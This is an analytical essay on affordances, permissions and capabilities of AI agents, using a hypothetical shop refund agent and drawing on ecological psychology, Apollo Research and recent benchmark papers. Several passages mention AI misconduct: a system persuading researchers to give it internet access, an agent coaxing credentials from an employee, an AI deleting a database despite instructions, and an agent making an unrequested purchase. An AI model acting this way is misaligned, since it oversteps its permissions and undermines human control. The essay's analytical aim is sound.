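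Bruineberg and colleagues also make a more ambitious reply by widening the notion of information. Instead of requiring a law, as Turvey's side does, they propose "general ecological information", which exists wherever one aspect of the environment makes another likely. A thermos that a colleague fills every morning affords pouring coffee, even though it is sometimes empty because the colleague is ill. An unopened beer can is informative about beer, even though the brewery occasionally makes a mistake.

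In *General Ecological Information Does Not Support the Perception of Anything* (2018), Wilson accepts that there are regularities such as beer cans containing beer, but denies that they are information in the relevant sense. The regularity links two things in the world, and the eye receives only light from the can. He prefers his colleague Sabrina Golonka's distinction between law-based and convention-based uses of information. When a person reaches for the can, its visible size and shape guide the hand throughout the movement, which is a law-based use. The convention that beer cans contain beer can help the person choose which can to pick up, but it doesn't affect how the arm moves. Wilson reserves the word "affordance" for the law-based kind of case.

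Rietveld and Kiverstein explain learning better than Chemero does. They define affordances by the abilities in a practice, so the affordance already exists when a beginner arrives, and more experienced people direct the beginner's attention to it. Wilson took this as a sign that their theory depends on the environment to explain affordances after all. He also objected that relational theories describe what a system does without identifying the parts that do it. Rietveld and Kiverstein replied that some systems can't easily be divided into parts in this way. An evaluator can sympathise with both sides. "This shop affords refunds to this agent" may be true, but it doesn't help the evaluator find which part to repair if the refunds stop.

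Much of this dispute is about light and touch, which a text-based refund agent doesn't have, but the question of whether an affordance must be perceivable still matters. In a recent post on Gibson's chapter, *The Theory of Affordances (Gibson, 1979, Chapter 8)* (2026), Wilson repeats that there must be information for an affordance, and in the comments he says that anything an organism can't perceive isn't one. He mentions changes in friction, which can affect action without any perceptible sign. A commenter objects that affordances and information only overlap, and that an animal can perceive only the affordances in the overlap. The commenter's usage is much safer for AI agents. If a lookup tool has undocumented write access, that access would not be an affordance by Wilson's rule, because no description mentions it, but the agent could still stumble on it and change an order.

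### Attempts to narrow the gap

Borowiecki concludes that research on movement "constrains but does not determine" what sort of thing an affordance is, so it does not settle the dispute between the two camps. The research shows that practice changes movement measurably. In one study, 26 people practised finger sequences for five weeks and became faster throughout, while the associated patterns of brain activity reorganised in the first two weeks and then settled. In another, reaction times for trained sequences fell from about 600 to 400 milliseconds in four days. Both camps can account for the effects of practice, as Borowiecki's example of a climbing wall shows. A novice tests each hold carefully, and an expert moves up the same holds fluently. A follower of Turvey can say that the wall's affordances are the same for both and that training has improved the climber's capacity to use them.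 A follower of Chemero can say that the affordance has changed because the climber, one of the two things it relates, has changed.

Measurements of this kind probably can't settle the disagreement, since both camps already accept that the climber's skill affects the climb. The same is true of benchmark scores. If a new model raises the share of correct refunds from 80 to 95 percent, one evaluator can report that the model makes better use of the same affordance, and another that the affordance itself has changed.

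Şahin and colleagues blame much of the confusion on people switching viewpoints without saying so. They imagine a person watching a robot dog with a ball. The dog's designers need to know what the dog can do with the ball. A description of the ball would list what it offers to both dogs and people. The person watching would attribute pushability to the dog and the ball together. Someone testing a refund agent is usually in the position of the person watching, which may be why evaluators find relational language natural.

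Koutamanis, who writes about architecture, also thinks the views seem more alike than different. He takes a relational approach, but he speaks of affordances only where there is an agent and calls the fit between one part and another a disposition. When somebody drives a screw, the connection between the hand and the handle is an interface in his terms, and the connections between the screwdriver and the screw, and between the screw and the wood, are protocols. People can hold a handle in many ways, while a tip either fits the screw or doesn't.

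The shop can use this division to decide how to test each part. The link between the refund tool and the payment service is a protocol, so ordinary software tests can check that it accepts valid requests and rejects the others. The model's use of the tool is more like the hand on the handle. It varies from one ticket to the next, so the evaluator needs to run many trials and measure a completion rate. Koutamanis cites research that also treats affordances as graded, describing them as an individual's probability of succeeding, a number that Chemero's formula doesn't include.

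### Three changes to the refund agent

Suppose the agent is working normally, and the harness counts as part of the back office. The shop then replaces the model with a cheaper one that mixes up order numbers, removes the refund tool, or revokes the permission to issue refunds. Revoking permission can mean adding a line to the model's instructions or cancelling credentials, and the difference matters. None of the four accounts was about AI agents, so the entries below are what their definitions imply.

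| What the shop does | Turvey: disposition of the environment | Stoffregen: property of the system | Chemero: relation between feature and ability | Rietveld and Kiverstein: relation to a practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the model with a worse one | The affordance remains, but the new model lacks the effectivity | The new system lacks the affordance | The relation doesn't hold for the new model, but still holds for the old one | The affordance remains, but the new model can't use it |
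| Removes the refund tool | The back office no longer affords refunds to the agent; the model keeps its effectivity | The system loses the affordance | The feature has gone; the model keeps its ability | Employees can still issue refunds; the agent has lost its access |
| Forbids refunds in the instructions | The affordance remains | The affordance remains; the agent's goals may change | The affordance remains, unless the rule counts as a feature of the situation | The affordance remains, but using it is now inappropriate |
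| Cancels the credentials | The back office no longer affords refunds to the agent | The system loses the affordance | The feature has gone; the model keeps its ability | Employees can still issue refunds; the agent has lost its access |

When the shop removes the tool or cancels the credentials, the accounts differ only in how they describe the change. They all imply that this agent can't issue refunds through that route and that the model is as skilled as before. On any account, evaluators should send a refund request, check that no money moves, and expect the agent to be able to issue refunds again if the shop restores the tool or credentials.

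When the model is replaced, however, someone who follows Turvey can keep last month's audit of the back office and test only the new model, perhaps against a simulated payment service. Someone who follows Stoffregen will want to test the new model in the real back office, because the affordance belongs to the two together. Separate measurements are enough when there is a known rule for combining them, as with Warren's steps and legs, but an evaluator has no such rule for a model and a payment system. Even if each passed its own tests, the new model might write amounts with a decimal comma where the old one used a point, and the payment service might read 40,00 as four thousand. It is therefore better here to follow Stoffregen and test the pair, even when the new model has higher benchmark scores than the old one.

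Turvey's terms have an advantage in the same case, though. If the new model is so poor that it never completes a refund, an evaluator using Stoffregen's terms could truthfully report that the system no longer has the affordance, and the shop might stop tracking it. But the credentials still work, so when the shop upgrades to a better model, the agent will be able to issue refunds again without anyone connecting a tool or granting a permission. An evaluator who had recorded the affordance as a standing property of the back office would have anticipated this, as would one who followed Rietveld and Kiverstein and asked what a competent agent could do there.

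The accounts could also lead to different tests when the shop only writes a rule against refunds. Koutamanis gives the example of a museum chair roped off as an exhibit. He holds that cultural constraints can remove possibilities for action, so he describes the chair as not sittable for visitors. Bruineberg and colleagues would presumably say that visitors can sit on it but are forbidden to. The choice of description matters more for the refund agent. An evaluator who followed Koutamanis would stop counting refunds among the agent's possible actions once the shop added its instruction, and would have no reason to test whether the model obeys it. On the other description, the agent can still issue refunds, so someone has to test how often it does.

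## Treating what an agent can do as a capability of the model

A pianist on a flight with no piano can still play the piano, in one ordinary sense of "can". Someone who thinks an agent's powers belong to its model can say much the same about the refund agent. On this view, in its first month at the shop the model already had the ability to handle refunds and lacked only the means.

There are good reasons to want an agent's abilities to belong to the model. A developer trains a model once and thousands of companies then use the same weights, so a finding about the weights would be useful to all of them. Differences in weights also explain why one model succeeds where another fails with identical tools. And anyone worried about a model being stolen needs to know what it could do with tools it doesn't have yet, because the thieves would supply their own.

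The view needs careful wording because the model itself never moves money. Its defenders should say that the model can produce the right requests, and that a working back office issues refunds when it receives them. They also have to explain what counts as having this capability, since the same model may succeed with one prompt and fail with another.

### When a model "tries"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do whatever it would reliably succeed at if it "tried". Philosophers have analysed human abilities in this way since the early twentieth century, but it is hard to say what trying could mean for a language model.

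Harding and Sharadin start from a simpler proposal, which they think most machine-learning researchers take for granted: a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it does it reliably. This rightly implies that a poor prompt doesn't remove a model's ability, just as dim lights don't remove a man's ability to tell Ming vases from forgeries. But the proposal also counts coincidental successes as abilities. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't added the two numbers. Real evaluations have run into the same problem. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the two had in common. GPT-4 turned out to have memorised most of a standard set of cause-and-effect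 questions.

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition. A model M is able to φ (where φ is any action, such as adding) if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across test questions:

*If the best explanation of M's output is that it is directed at φ-ing, then M succeeds in φ-ing.*

"Trying" is their shorthand for the if-clause, and they don't claim that a model has intentions. They test for it by changing the input. An output counts as directed at φ-ing when:

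1. it changes if the tester alters something that matters to φ, and
2. it stays the same if the tester alters something that doesn't.

A model that is adding 23 and 34 should give a different answer when 23 becomes 24, and the same answer when the question asks for "the sum of" the numbers instead of using a plus sign. A model told to output 57 fails the first condition. A model told to output a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even if it happens to output 57. Neither condition requires a correct answer, so a model can meet both, and count as trying to add, while getting the sum wrong.

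The same test works for refunds. The model's request should change if the tester changes the order number in a ticket, but not if the tester only makes the customer's complaint more polite.

An evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the test and measures success on the rest. Suppose the refund model receives 1,000 tickets that deserve a refund. It writes a refund request for 600 of them and sends the other 400 customers an apology. If 570 of the 600 requests are correct, the model's success rate when it tries is 95 percent, but its completion rate is only 57 percent. The success rate is the better guide to the model's capability, though the shop's customers will care about the completion rate. Harding and Sharadin recommend also reporting how often a model tries, and they warn against relying on the success rate when the model tries only in a narrow range of cases.

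They identify the model with its architecture and parameters, which define a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token that might come next. Everything else is a background condition, including the prompt, the method of picking a token from the scores, any content filter, and any system that acts on the output. For the refund agent, the background conditions include the harness, the tools and the permissions. To assess a general capability, the evaluator holds the model and the definition of success fixed and searches for background conditions in which the model does well. To assess what a model can do in one deployment, the evaluator also fixes whatever the users can't change. In a web application, that usually leaves only the prompt to vary.

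This account helps explain the effects of safety training. Developers often train a model on people's preferences between its answers, after which it rarely produces hate speech. But clever prompts or a little further training can bring the hate speech back. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly affects how often the model tries and leaves it about as able to succeed when it does. They admit that an imaginary, perfect form of this training would be a problem for the account. If no prompt could ever get the model to try, it would be natural to say that the model had lost the capability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Keith Lehrer raised the same difficulty about people in 1968. His example was someone whose horror of red sweets leaves them unable to choose one, although they would take one if they chose to. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring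 that some suitable action be practically available to the model. They measure an action's availability by how likely the model is to produce text that carries it out.

The test for trying has limits too. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so there may be nothing irrelevant to alter. Behavioural evidence also can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Harding and Sharadin think evaluators may sometimes have to look at the computation inside the model.

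### General and specific ability

The pianist on the flight has the general ability to play but not the specific ability, because she can't play here and now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) makes the distinction with two equally well-trained tennis players. The one standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the specific ability to serve, while the one miles from any court has only the general ability.

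This removes much of the apparent conflict over the shop's first month, when the model had the general ability to write correct refund requests but the agent lacked the specific ability to issue a refund. Harding and Sharadin treat a perfect content filter similarly. The model keeps its general ability to produce harmful text, which the filter masks, but the model and filter together can't deliver any.

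Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. Some explain a specific ability as a general ability plus an opportunity. This suits the model-centred view, because an evaluator can test the model, list its tools and combine the two. Others hold that a general ability is nothing more than having the specific ability across a certain range of circumstances. On that account, an evaluator can't establish the general ability without specifying those circumstances, which for an AI agent include tools.

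### Three nested sets of capabilities

Apollo Research built a similar distinction into its framework for auditors. The framework is about AI systems, by which it means a model together with its standing prompts and any database from which it retrieves text. Affordances are resources and opportunities in the system's environment. Apollo sorts what a system could do into three sets:

- **Contextual capabilities** are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has.
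- **Reachable capabilities** also include what it could do with further affordances that it could obtain from its present position.
- **Absolute capabilities** are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it could ever obtain them.

Each set contains the one before it. Apollo's example of a purely absolute capability is a trained chatbot that its developer has saved in cold storage. It can't chat or load itself onto a computer, but it would chat if someone loaded it. Similarly, a system with no internet connection may be able to browse the web in the absolute sense. For a reachable capability, Apollo imagines a system like GPT-4 that can't add two six-digit numbers by itself but could use its web browser to find an online calculator and add them with that.

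The middle set, reachable capabilities, is the most useful addition to the philosophers' distinction. A shop agent without a refund tool might have an email account and be able to persuade an employee to send it the payment credentials. Refunds would then be among its reachable capabilities, although a list of its current tools would not show them. Apollo gives a more worrying case, in which a highly capable system with only a text terminal persuades the researchers at the other end to give it internet access.

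In symbols that Apollo doesn't use, let D(s, a) be everything that system s could do with affordances a, and let a₀ be the affordances it has now. Then:

- contextual capabilities = D(s, a₀)
- reachable capabilities = the union of D(s, a) over a₀ and every a that s could obtain from a₀
- absolute capabilities = the union of D(s, a) over every a in A, the set of all hypothetical affordances

### Whether absolute capabilities stay constant

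Apollo holds that when a system gains affordances, its contextual and reachable capabilities grow but its absolute capabilities stay the same. The present affordances, a₀, don't appear in the last line of the formulas, so changing them can't change the absolute capabilities. The claim is therefore true by definition, and no experiment could confirm or refute it, though one could show that some change to a system altered more than its affordances.

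In practice, many changes do. Apollo itself observes that developers who connect a tool usually add a prompt that teaches the system how to use it. It also holds that a system with one prompt has different absolute capabilities from the same weights with another, because the prompt is part of the system. When the shop connected the refund tool, the harness began to include a description of that tool in the model's context. If that description counts as part of the system's prompt, the shop changed the agent's absolute capabilities along with its affordances. A purer example would be a shop that renews expired credentials and leaves every word of the context alone. (Scaffolding raises a related problem, because Apollo lists it on both sides of the division.)

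Documents are hard to classify for the same reason. Apollo writes that adding material about hacking to a retrieval database may give a system new absolute capabilities. But if the system finds the same material with a web browser, the browser is an affordance, and what the system learns to do from the material was already among its absolute capabilities. So the classification depends on how the system gets the text, even if the model has the same words in its context either way.

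Affordances can also change a system over time. If a developer keeps training a model on its own interactions with real tools, access to those tools will affect the weights. Apollo considers this kind of training riskier than training on a fixed collection of text. The constancy claim is only about a system at one moment, so an auditor shouldn't infer from it that a model will stay the same after it gets new tools.

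The larger problem is the set A, because "any hypothetical set of available affordances", taken literally, includes tools that nobody has built. A program that picks words at random would issue perfect refunds if it were connected to a tool that responds to any text by finding the next customer who deserves a refund and paying the right amount. A similar tool could exist for every task, so every system that outputs text would have every absolute capability.

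That can't be what Apollo intended. Its framework describes absolute capabilities as growing during training, often by a lot, while the system still has almost no affordances. If A contained every imaginable tool, training would have no capabilities left to add. Apollo does exclude arbitrary or random behaviours of the kind an untrained system might produce, but the refunds in this example are useful and correct, and only the text that triggers them is random. Nor can Apollo disallow outside help, because it counts six-digit addition with a calculator as a reachable capability, and every reachable capability is also an absolute one.

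Harding and Sharadin face the same question, because their definition requires only that *some* background conditions exist in which the model succeeds, and they count outside systems among those conditions. Their test for trying excludes the random program, because its output doesn't depend on the ticket and so isn't directed at refunding anyone. But suppose a less extreme tool needs only an order number, and then checks the customer's identity, decides whether a refund is due and works out the amount. A weak model that could only copy the order number from an email would pass the test, because its output would change with the order and stay the same when the customer reworded the complaint. By this standard the model can handle refunds, even though the tool does everything except copy the order number.

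### Naming the tools in advance

The best reply is to restrict A to a reference set of tools that the evaluator names before testing. The evaluator then claims only that the model can do something with tools from that set. Everyday claims about ability work this way. *On General and Non-General Abilities* (Kittle, 2022) points out that someone who says "I can play tennis" normally means on a proper court in good weather, and isn't claiming to be able to play in a sandstorm.

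Kittle argues that identifying a general ability requires specifying a set of hypothetical circumstances as well as an action. He imagines Marvin, who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards only while one particular song is playing, and Margot, who can do it to any music but not in silence. Both have a general ability to memorise cards even when no music is playing, but their abilities differ, and only the circumstances can explain how.

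A referee objected that this makes abilities too easy to have, since a mediocre tennis player could claim the ability to beat a grand slam champion provided that somebody had first anaesthetised and hobbled the champion. Kittle accepts this result. The player does have the ability to beat a champion in that state, which a complete beginner lacks, but it is a different ability from beating a healthy champion. The same answer works for the miraculous refund tool. A random program can issue refunds with a tool that does everything, but this is a different ability from issuing them with the shop's ordinary tools.

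The evaluator therefore has to choose a sensible set of tools. One reasonable rule is to leave out any tool that performs the action being tested. For example, the model could have a calculator in a test of handling refunds, but not in a test of arithmetic. This rule won't settle every case, because a tool can do some or most of a job, so the evaluator should also report what each tool does.

Another approach chooses which tools to count by considering who might use the model. The European Commission's code of practice does this, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what AI companies report with what the code requires. Companies that sign the code have to draw out a model's abilities with methods, such as adding tools and scaffolding, that match both "the capabilities of potential misuse actors" and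 the way the companies expect people to use the model. Tests would therefore include a tool that a criminal group could plausibly build, but not one that would take a decade of research.

When evaluators compare models, the same conditions may suit one model better than another. Harding and Sharadin therefore want evaluators to find the best prompt for each model instead of using one prompt for all. This approach seems right for prompts but riskier for tools, because a weak model with an excellent tool could outscore a strong model with a poor one. Evaluators should probably keep the tools the same and vary the prompts. Some developers train their models on particular tools, however, so using the same tools could still favor some models.

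A restricted set also makes the constancy claim more informative. If the reference set contains the refund tool, the evaluator can assess the model's capability before the shop connects that tool, and connecting it won't change the verdict. The verdict doesn't cover tools outside the set that are invented later. Apollo notes that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but can't conclusively show that it lacks one. Restricting the set of tools narrows the search, but a tester still can't try every prompt.

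The reply requires defenders of the model-centred view to concede that "this model can handle refunds" is short for "this model can handle refunds with tools like these", which mentions the environment as well as the model. They still keep the part of the view that matters most to them, because when two models differ in what they can do with the same tools under their best prompts, it is natural to attribute the difference to the models.

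### Regulating affordances instead of capabilities

Later work on AI risk has used the division mainly to decide where to intervene. In the *Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, consider how governments can prepare for AI systems that people can no longer direct or stop. They call capabilities and propensities (what a system tends to do) intrinsic factors. They write that rules based on these would be ideal, but that policymakers can't yet act on them because researchers disagree about too much.

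Some of the disagreement is about which capabilities a system would need to escape control. Lists overlap on deception and self-replication, but only some include persuasion or hacking. Researchers also dispute what each capability consists of, including whether a system that survives and adapts on its own must be able to copy itself. Nobody has established how much of a capability is too much. Anthropic set one threshold for AI research at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, whereas Google DeepMind's was whether a system had substantially accelerated AI progress. Such thresholds also tend to cover one capability at a time, although loss of control might result from several together.

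Stix and colleagues therefore turn to three extrinsic factors:

- **Deployment context** is the use of a system in a particular setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army carries different risks from one that helps the same army choose targets.
- **Affordances** have the same meaning as in Apollo's earlier framework.
- **Permissions** are authorisations to exercise capabilities through those affordances. A system may have technical access to a social media site but no permission to post there, or permission to post but no access.

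They advise asking whether a task needs each affordance, considering every action the affordance could enable, and granting only the minimum permissions. For the refund agent, the shop would ask whether the lookup tool needs write access before asking how good the model is at altering orders.

This is sensible advice under uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the need to know about capabilities. What a system can do with an email account depends on how persuasive it is. A shop that doesn't know how persuasive its system is can assume the worst, but it will then refuse tools that would have been harmless and useful. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions make systems less useful, and they expect commercial and strategic pressure to loosen the restrictions. They also think that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant further access.

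Their own examples show that permissions vary in strength. One AI system deleted an entire database despite an instruction not to modify the code. OpenAI's Operator agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before making purchases. In both cases the system lacked permission but still had the affordance, like a refund agent whose limit appears only in its instructions.

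The playbook's definition of a capability also differs slightly from Apollo's earlier one, covering what a system can do when "optimally elicited and sufficiently resourced". This sounds narrower than any hypothetical affordances, but the definition doesn't specify which resources are sufficient, so an evaluator using it still has to name the tools.

Other recent publications draw the line elsewhere or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines capabilities as the tasks an AI system can perform and how competently it performs them. It gives a calculator that improves a system's arithmetic as an example of scaffolding, so by its definition a new tool can increase a system's capabilities. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, counts both choosing the right tool and exchanging data with outside services as capabilities.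 Without a connection to the payment service, the refund model could still have the first capability but not the second.

Software designers go further and apply the word "capability" to tools. *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) defines an "invocable capability" as a self-contained piece of software functionality that an agent can run without human help. By that definition, the shop's refund tool is itself a capability. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes a design for running many agents together, defines a capability as a description of something that an actor or system can do, whether a model, a tool or a human provides it. If the shop found "issue refunds" in a catalogue of such capabilities, it would know that it could get refunds issued, but an employee might issue them rather than a model or a tool.

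## Drawing the line between agent and environment

Turvey placed affordances in the environment, Stoffregen and Chemero placed them in the environment and the agent together, and Apollo Research separates what a system could do from the affordances it has. Applying any of these views requires first deciding where the agent ends. Suppose the refund model sometimes writes 40,00 with a decimal comma, and the harness converts it to 40.00 before sending the request to the back office. If the harness belongs to the environment, the back office offers something extra, because it accepts amounts written with a comma. If the same harness code belongs to the agent, the agent has a better effectivity, because it always sends amounts with a decimal point.

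Stoffregen required that an affordance belong to neither the agent nor the environment alone, so an evaluator can nearly eliminate an affordance by moving enough parts across the boundary between them. If the payment service and the order database counted as parts of the agent, for example, the agent would contain nearly everything needed to issue a refund, and the environment would contribute little.

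### Tools as extensions of the body

Ecological psychologists first met this problem with hand tools. Gibson, in *The Meaningful Environment*, an earlier chapter of his 1979 book, wrote that a tool in use is almost a part of the user's body, and so no longer part of the environment. When the user puts it down, it becomes an ordinary object again. He thought this was even more true of clothing. He took this to suggest that the boundary between animal and environment "is not fixed at the surface of the skin but can shift".

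People allow for tools when they judge what they can reach. In an experiment at Illinois State University, 19 students stood almost three metres from an upright board and told an experimenter how high to raise a small object so that they could just touch it. They imagined reaching from the floor, from a 23-centimetre step stool, or with a plastic rod that would extend their reach by about the same amount. They made their judgments without approaching the board or picking up the rod, and the experimenter measured their real reach afterward. The students underestimated their reach in all three conditions, but by similar proportions. Their judgments came to 89 percent of their real reach from the floor and 93 percent with the rod, a difference that was not statistically significant.

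The rod fits Gibson's description of a tool, but the stool added about as much to the students' reach, and hardly anyone would call a stool part of the body. The students also made their judgments while the rod was across the room, so by Gibson's rule it was still part of the environment. We therefore can't use a gain in reach to decide which side of the boundary something is on.

Some evidence suggests that using a tool differs from merely holding one. *Tool use affects perceived distance* (Witt, Proffitt and Epstein, 2005) found that targets looked nearer to people who could reach them with a tool, but only if they intended to use it. The effect may not be reliable, though. In another experiment, six participants judged distances the same way whether they touched the targets with a hand or a stick.

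Counting a tool as part of an AI agent only while it is "in use" would be awkward, because an evaluator needs a boundary that stays fixed for the whole test. The harness might run the refund tool for a second or two per ticket, so the boundary would change dozens of times in an afternoon.

### What changes when the boundary moves

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers have worked out exactly how the choice of boundary matters. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that this step can count as part of the game or part of the player. The program behaves identically either way, but the true value of a move, meaning the expected reward from it, may differ.

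Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both.

- If the blurring belongs to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0. The prediction is off by 0.5 every time, and its mean squared error is 0.25.
- If the blurring belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, which pays 1 half the time. Its true value is 0.5, so the prediction is exactly right.

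A standard theorem guarantees the learner an average reward of at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

where v* is the best achievable average (here 0.5), C reflects how well the data cover the available actions (here 1), ε is the error from fitting to limited data (here 0), and ε_approx is the mean squared error just calculated. With the blurring in the environment, the guarantee is 0.5. With the blurring in the agent, it is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5, which is useless, since no reward is below zero. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases.

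Jiang responded by developing an analysis that gives the same guarantee wherever the boundary lies. Evaluators of AI agents can do something similar by reporting the share of tickets that end in a correct refund as their main result. That share is the same whether or not the harness counts as part of the agent. Claims about how skilled the agent is, or how much the back office offers, still depend on the boundary.

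Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this is true of agency in general, meaning a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. On their account, measuring agency requires first choosing a boundary and settling other questions, such as what counts as a meaningful goal. They cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person using a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. They call such choices arbitrary and leave open which principles for making them are defensible.

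### Components that are hard to place

Apollo put scaffolding on both sides of its division. Its framework lists scaffolding and system prompts among the parameters that make up an AI system, but later lists scaffolding with "actuators" and "interfaces" among the sources of a system's affordances. Apollo does separate scaffolding programs, which pass one model's output to another and influence affordances, from scaffolding prompts, which guide a model in using that output and shape capabilities.

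The distinction between affordances and capabilities is hard to apply when a developer adds both at once. One of Apollo's examples is Tree of Thought, in which one model proposes several possible next steps and a second evaluates them. The second model needs a program that delivers the proposals and a prompt that explains how to judge them. If the answers improve, an auditor could report a new affordance, a new capability or both. Apollo recommends an audit in either case, but says that a system's absolute capabilities stay constant when only its affordances change. Whether they count as constant here therefore depends on how the auditor classifies the change.

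A more recent definition avoids the double listing by putting the whole harness inside the agent. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a comparison of AI agents on medical tasks, define an agent as the pair (m, h), where m is the model and h is the harness. The harness consists of three procedures, C, U and T. As long as T does not end the run, each step t goes as follows:

1. C builds the context from the current state: c_t = C(s_t).
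2. The model produces an action a_t from that context.
3. U carries out the action in the environment, collects the result and updates the state to s_{t+1}.

Prompts, tool formats and the rules for retrying and stopping all belong to h. When Wang and colleagues swapped one harness for another, they kept the tasks, environments, model, serving software, context window and time limit the same, so a reader can tell what they counted as part of the harness and what they didn't. But their state s includes both the agent's files and plan and the state of the environment, so the definition doesn't settle whether a file the agent has written is part of the agent.

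Sources also disagree about whether permissions belong to the agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) proposes a "Harness Card" on which developers would describe their harness, including the permission model and any points where a human must approve an action. If the agent is a model and a harness, those rules are part of the agent. Apollo treats a requirement to ask a person before spending money as a guardrail that limits affordances, which puts the same kind of rule outside the agent. Both choices are reasonable, but an evaluator who borrows from both sources could easily count the rule twice or leave it out.

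The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that the harness puts before each user's message. Once a shop has written it, the prompt usually counts as part of the agent, because it is present in every run. In a comparison of models, however, it is one of the test conditions.

Tool descriptions are also text in the context, but they describe the environment. Suppose a refund tool takes an amount in cents, but its description gives the unit as dollars. To refund $40, the model enters 40, and the customer receives 40 cents. The shop can fix this by correcting the description, without changing the tool. It therefore helps to group the description with the prompt, and the tool's code and credentials with the environment.

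Memory files are harder to place. After three months, the refund agent may have noted, for example, that orders with numbers beginning with B are in an older database. A test with an empty memory would measure a different agent from the one that serves customers. If the shop copies the notes whenever it copies the agent, they belong with the agent, and the evaluator should save them with the results. But if employees or other programs can edit the file, someone checking for tampering should treat it as part of the environment.

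Retry logic, the code that repeats failed calls, can completely hide differences between models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a benchmark in which an agent downloads trade records from a deliberately unreliable service, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the rest. In the original version, the harness did the retrying, cleaning and submitting. Kimi and Claude, two leading models, each averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then gave those decisions to the model and scored the records against the correct answers, because the original scoring had accepted invented records. With both changes, eight models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Neither change alone produced this spread.

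Zhang, Motaali and colleagues conclude that a benchmark score supports a claim about a model's decisions only if the model makes those decisions. Otherwise, the benchmark's developers should either return the decisions to the model or label the score as the whole system's. Returning them can add a new source of failure. In this case, the model also had to copy out the entire set of records, so the weakest models may have failed at copying rather than at deciding when to retry. In the refund shop, who decides also matters for safety, because repeating a call that timed out after the money moved could pay the customer twice.

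*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, an online text on reinforcement learning, provides a useful test for the permission layer. It places the boundary at "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". Reward calculation is therefore outside the agent, even if the agent knows how it works. By this test, the shop's 100-dollar limit is outside the agent if the payment service enforces it, but inside if the agent can edit the settings file where the limit is stored. A shop that relies on a limit the agent can edit has less protection than it thinks.

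Other agents can fall on either side of the line. Gibson counted other people and animals as part of the environment and thought they provided its richest affordances. But people can also judge what they could do as a pair. In one experiment, 16 students, half of them large and half small, each judged the narrowest gap they could walk through with a child beside them, and their judgments matched what the pairs then managed. For the refund agent, a fraud checker run by the payment company belongs to the environment, since the shop doesn't control it. A second model that the harness calls to summarise a long complaint is better treated as part of the agent. Wang and colleagues treat such calls this way and count them toward the agent's budget for the run.

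### Choosing a boundary for a decision

Abel and colleagues are right that nothing in the software determines the boundary, but someone with a decision to make has fewer reasonable places to draw it. A workable rule is to put everything the decision would change on one side and hold the other side constant.

| Decision | Agent | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model to buy | The model | The shop's harness, prompt, tools and permissions, and the systems they act on |
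| Whether to approve a deployment | The model, harness, prompt, memory files and permissions | The payment service, the order database, customers and other companies' agents |
| Whether to grant a permission | The model, harness, prompt and memory files | The permission layer, the credentials and the systems behind them |

In the first row, the shop compares models within its own harness. If a vendor sells a model only with the vendor's harness, the shop is buying both, so both belong in the middle column. In the last row, the permission layer counts as environment even if some of its code is in the harness, because the shop wants to know what the same agent would do with a higher refund limit.

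The evaluator should then publish the boundary with the result, including the version of each component, and keep it fixed throughout the comparison. To see why, suppose the shop tests its agent on 100 tickets that each deserve a refund. The model writes a correct request for 80 of them. In another 15, its only mistake is a decimal comma, which the harness converts. In the last five, it gives the wrong order number and no money moves. The completion rate is 95 percent, and there are two accurate ways to describe it:

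- With the model as the agent, the agent writes a correct request for 80 percent of tickets. The environment pays out on correct requests and also on requests with a decimal comma.
- With the model and harness as the agent, the agent sends the payment service a correct request for 95 percent of tickets. The environment pays out on correct requests.

Another shop whose harness doesn't convert commas should use the first description and expect a completion rate of about 80 percent on similar tickets. The second is more useful to a manager deciding whether to approve this agent as it stands. Mixing them would be a mistake, because if the shop had recorded 80 percent for last year's model under the first boundary and 95 percent for this year's under the second, it would see a gain of 15 points even if the two models were equally good.

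### Whether any division is artificial

One could object that all of this divides something that only works as a whole. Customers never deal with a model by itself, and neither the model nor the harness can issue a refund without the other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that crediting an agent's performance to one of its parts is a category error. They accept it as a description of deployment, where a company rightly cares about the combined result. But they reply that a comparison of models must isolate each model's contribution, because otherwise readers can't learn what they want to know from the ranking.

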